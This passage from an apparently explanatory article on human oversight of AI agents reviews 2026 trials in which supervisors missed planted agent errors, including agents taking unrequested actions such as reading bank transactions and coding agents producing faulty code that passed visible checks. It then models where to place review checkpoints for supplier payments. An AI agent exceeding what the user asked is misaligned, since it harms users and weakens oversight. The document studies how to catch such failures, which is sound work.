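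The experts in *EduPanel* also often recognised a bad AI rating without changing their own. The tester should therefore count a payment error as caught only if the reviewer stops or corrects the payment. The tester should also read the reviewer's reason, since a reviewer can stop a faulty payment for the wrong reason.

### Trials with people supervising agents

In several 2026 trials, researchers planted errors in agents' work, and the people supervising the agents missed many of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an assistant through a scripted, simulated day of 18 actions, in sessions that averaged about 11 minutes. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions. The 34 people who had to approve every action let through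 40% of these and spent about eight seconds on each decision. They also allowed 94% of the actions the task required.

Another group first set a rule for each type of action: allow, ask or never. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions when the assistant asked. Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, so the comparison wasn't fully random. The definition of an error is also debatable. Most people in every group approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have wanted it.

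That doubt applies less to bugs in code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code that passed the visible checks. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers whether they feel sure is a poor substitute for a test. The share fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so a test with only one or two planted errors can badly overestimate or underestimate how many errors reviewers catch.

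Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the fault and 5.8 on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone to repairs, so the difference doesn't prove that longer reviews catch more faults.

The most useful trial for choosing a checkpoint kept the checkpoint in the same place and varied what approvers saw on screen. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 actions each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one case, the user had told the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent then asked to send the auditor a file, and only its earlier steps showed that the file contained the raw invoices.

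| What the reviewer saw | Bad actions approved | Good actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

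d′ rose from about 1.3 with the first display to 1.8 with the last, so reviewers got better at telling violations from acceptable actions, not just more suspicious. Most of the gain came from adding information. The further gain from rearranging it could be chance, because only 20 people used each display. Neither of the two fuller displays did better than the other on violations that depended on several linked steps.

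Other studies also suggest that the display matters, but that a richer one isn't always better. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), an agent read a list of existing reviews but didn't use it to filter out old ones before updating a spreadsheet. The mistake was hard to detect in the finished sheet, but a diagram of the workflow showed the missing connection. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested a new display with 12 people, who found errors faster than with the old one. Overall accuracy barely changed, and when participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it. A designer who measured only speed and confidence would have judged the new display clearly better.

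All these trials contained far more errors than most real queues, and people look harder when they expect to find something. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) showed a similar effect in an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checking financial briefs. When Lijo told it that 3% of the drafts were wrong, although the true rate was 30%, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs. When Lijo gave it the true rate, it let none through. People may not respond as strongly, but they would probably catch a smaller share of errors at work than in a trial where half the cases are bad.

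### A month of supplier payments

The following example shows how to use such rates to choose a placement. All of its inputs are invented.

An agent makes 1,000 supplier payments a month for a company. For each one, it finds the supplier's records, works out what the company owes, decides what to pay and sends the money. In a typical month, 36 payments contain one error each, and an uncaught error costs $5,000. Reviewer time costs $1 a minute. The company is considering a two-minute final approval that shows a summary, a four-minute evidence check on the records the agent found, and a six-minute final approval that shows both the summary and the source records.

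| Stage where the error enters | Errors a month | Caught by summary approval | Caught by evidence check | Caught by approval with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 20 | 10% | 70% | 60% |
| Interpretation | 10 | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| Decision | 5 | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Execution | 1 | 80% | 0% | 80% |

On average, the summary approval stops 2 search errors, 2 interpretation errors, 3 decision errors and 0.8 execution errors, or 7.8 in all. That saves $39,000 and costs $2,000 in reviewer time, for a net saving of $37,000. If the company uses both short checks, the evidence check stops 14 search errors, and the summary approval then stops 10% of the remaining six.

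| Design | Reviewer time | Errors stopped | Net benefit a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary approval | $2,000 | 7.8 | $37,000 |
| Evidence check | $4,000 | 14 | $66,000 |
| Both | $6,000 | 20.4 | $96,000 |
| Approval with source records | $6,000 | 19.8 | $93,000 |

The evidence check beats the summary approval, even though it covers only one of the four stages, because most errors enter during the search. But the company can gain nearly as much by leaving the reviewer at the end and showing them the records, so what the reviewer sees can matter as much as where the check sits. The $3,000 difference between the last two designs isn't a good reason to choose one over the other, because it disappears if the evidence check catches two-thirds of search errors instead of 70%.

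### The value of a checkpoint

The same calculation works for any checkpoint:

V = Σ nₛ dₛ hₛ − Fk − Ntw

The sum covers every stage *s* at which errors enter. nₛ is the number of errors from that stage that reach the checkpoint, dₛ is the share of them the reviewer catches, and hₛ is the harm that catching one at the checkpoint still prevents, minus the cost of fixing it. *F* is the number of good cases the reviewer stops, and *k* is the cost of each. *N* is the number of reviews, *t* is the minutes each takes, and *w* is the cost of a minute.

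A checkpoint's value depends on the other checkpoints, because an earlier one reduces nₛ. The summary approval is worth $37,000 on its own, but adds only $30,000 when it follows the evidence check.

The payments example leaves out false alarms. Suppose the approval with source records also stops 14% of the 964 correct payments, close to the false alarm rate for the last display in the trial by Hossain and colleagues. If each delay costs $50, the roughly 135 false alarms reduce the net benefit from $93,000 to about $86,000. If the delays made suppliers stop deliveries, the false alarms could easily cost more than the errors.

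The formula can also help set the length of a review. Lijo borrows a model from search theory in which the chance of finding an error within *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−t/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. If four minutes catches 70% of search errors, κ is about 3.3 minutes and eight minutes would catch 91%. Extending the evidence check to eight minutes would raise its net benefit from $66,000 to $83,000. The net benefit would peak at about $85,000 with a review of roughly 11 minutes, so the company's four-minute check is too short on these assumptions. The gains would stop sooner if some errors can't be found in the records.

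### When the ranking changes

The ranking depends on when the harm occurs, how tired the reviewers get and how severe the worst error would be. The table below changes one assumption at a time.

| Design | Original case | Half the harm from search errors comes before the final step | Hit rates fall by a fifth when one person does 2,000 reviews | The execution error costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
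| Summary approval | $37,000 | $32,000 | $37,000 | $833,000 |
| Evidence check | $66,000 | $66,000 | $66,000 | $66,000 |
| Both | $96,000 | $94,500 | $76,700 | $892,000 |
| Approval with source records | $93,000 | $63,000 | $93,000 | $889,000 |

Early harm could occur if the agent finds the wrong supplier's record and emails confidential prices to that supplier before anyone reviews the payment. A reviewer at the end can stop the payment but can't take back the email. The approval with source records still catches as many errors, but it becomes less valuable than the evidence check. If all the harm from search errors came before the final step, catching them there would have no value.

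In the next column, the same person does every review. Using both short checks means 2,000 reviews a month instead of 1,000, and a relative drop of just over 3% in their hit rates is enough to erase their advantage. There is some evidence that hit rates fall with volume. *Temporal effects in a security inspection task* (Ghylin, Drury and colleagues, 2007) analysed certified screeners who worked for four hours or through 1,000 images. Hits and false alarms both fell, which suggests that the screeners became less willing to stop a bag, not worse at recognising threats. If fatigue depends on minutes worked instead of the number of requests, it should affect both designs equally, since each takes 100 hours a month.

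Giving the second check to another person avoids some of this, but that person may put in less effort if they can see the first person's verdict. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), pairs of people inspected images one after the other. Second inspectors who could see the first person's marks searched for less time, although pairs still found more than people working alone. When the second inspectors couldn't see the marks, Cymek found no sign of reduced effort. A company with two reviewers could therefore show both the same records but hide the first reviewer's verdict until the second has decided.

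In the last column, the execution error is a payment with several extra zeros. The summary approval was the worst design, but here it is worth more than 12 times as much as the evidence check, because the extra zeros are easy to see at the end and don't exist during the search. If one of the 20 search errors cost $1 million instead, the evidence check would be worth $762,500 and the summary approval $136,500. The stage at which a rare disaster occurs can therefore matter more than everything else in the error log.

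Even so, a reviewer who catches 80% of million-dollar mistakes lets one through about every five months. A company that couldn't survive one should put a payment limit in the software, whatever the average benefit of the approval.

### Replacing the invented figures

A company that wants to use this calculation has to measure its own hit rates, and small tests leave a wide margin of error. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted search errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. If they catch 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 79%. The smaller test may still be enough to choose between the evidence check and the summary approval, because even at 46% the evidence check would be worth $42,000, compared with $37,000 for the summary approval. The summary approval's rates need testing too, though, and choosing between designs that are $3,000 apart takes far more data.

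Planting many errors at once would make them unrealistically common. Planting ten a month among 1,000 payments raises the error rate only from 3.6% to about 4.6%, but collecting 20 for each of the four stages then takes eight months. During that time, the company could also compare two screen designs by randomly assigning each payment to one of them. It should record how long each review takes, separately for good and bad payments, because a busy reviewer may spend two minutes on a check that the designer expected to take six.

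Testing with known errors takes more work than ticking off requirements. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that tests of the EU's rules on human oversight will range from checklists to experiments, and notes that good experiments need people trained in user studies. A checklist can confirm that a reviewer has a button for refusing a payment, but measuring how often they press it when they should requires a test with known errors.

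The company should also trace every real failure back to the stage where it entered, using the same coding as the original error log, and list each checkpoint it passed and what the reviewer saw there. It should audit a random sample of approved payments as well. The errors found in these ways show whether the planted errors were realistic. Suppose the evidence check stops 14 real search errors in a month, but audits and complaints later reveal 12 that it missed. The check caught at most 54% of the real errors (14 of 26), even if it caught 70% of the planted ones. The tester should model the next planted errors on the 12 it missed.
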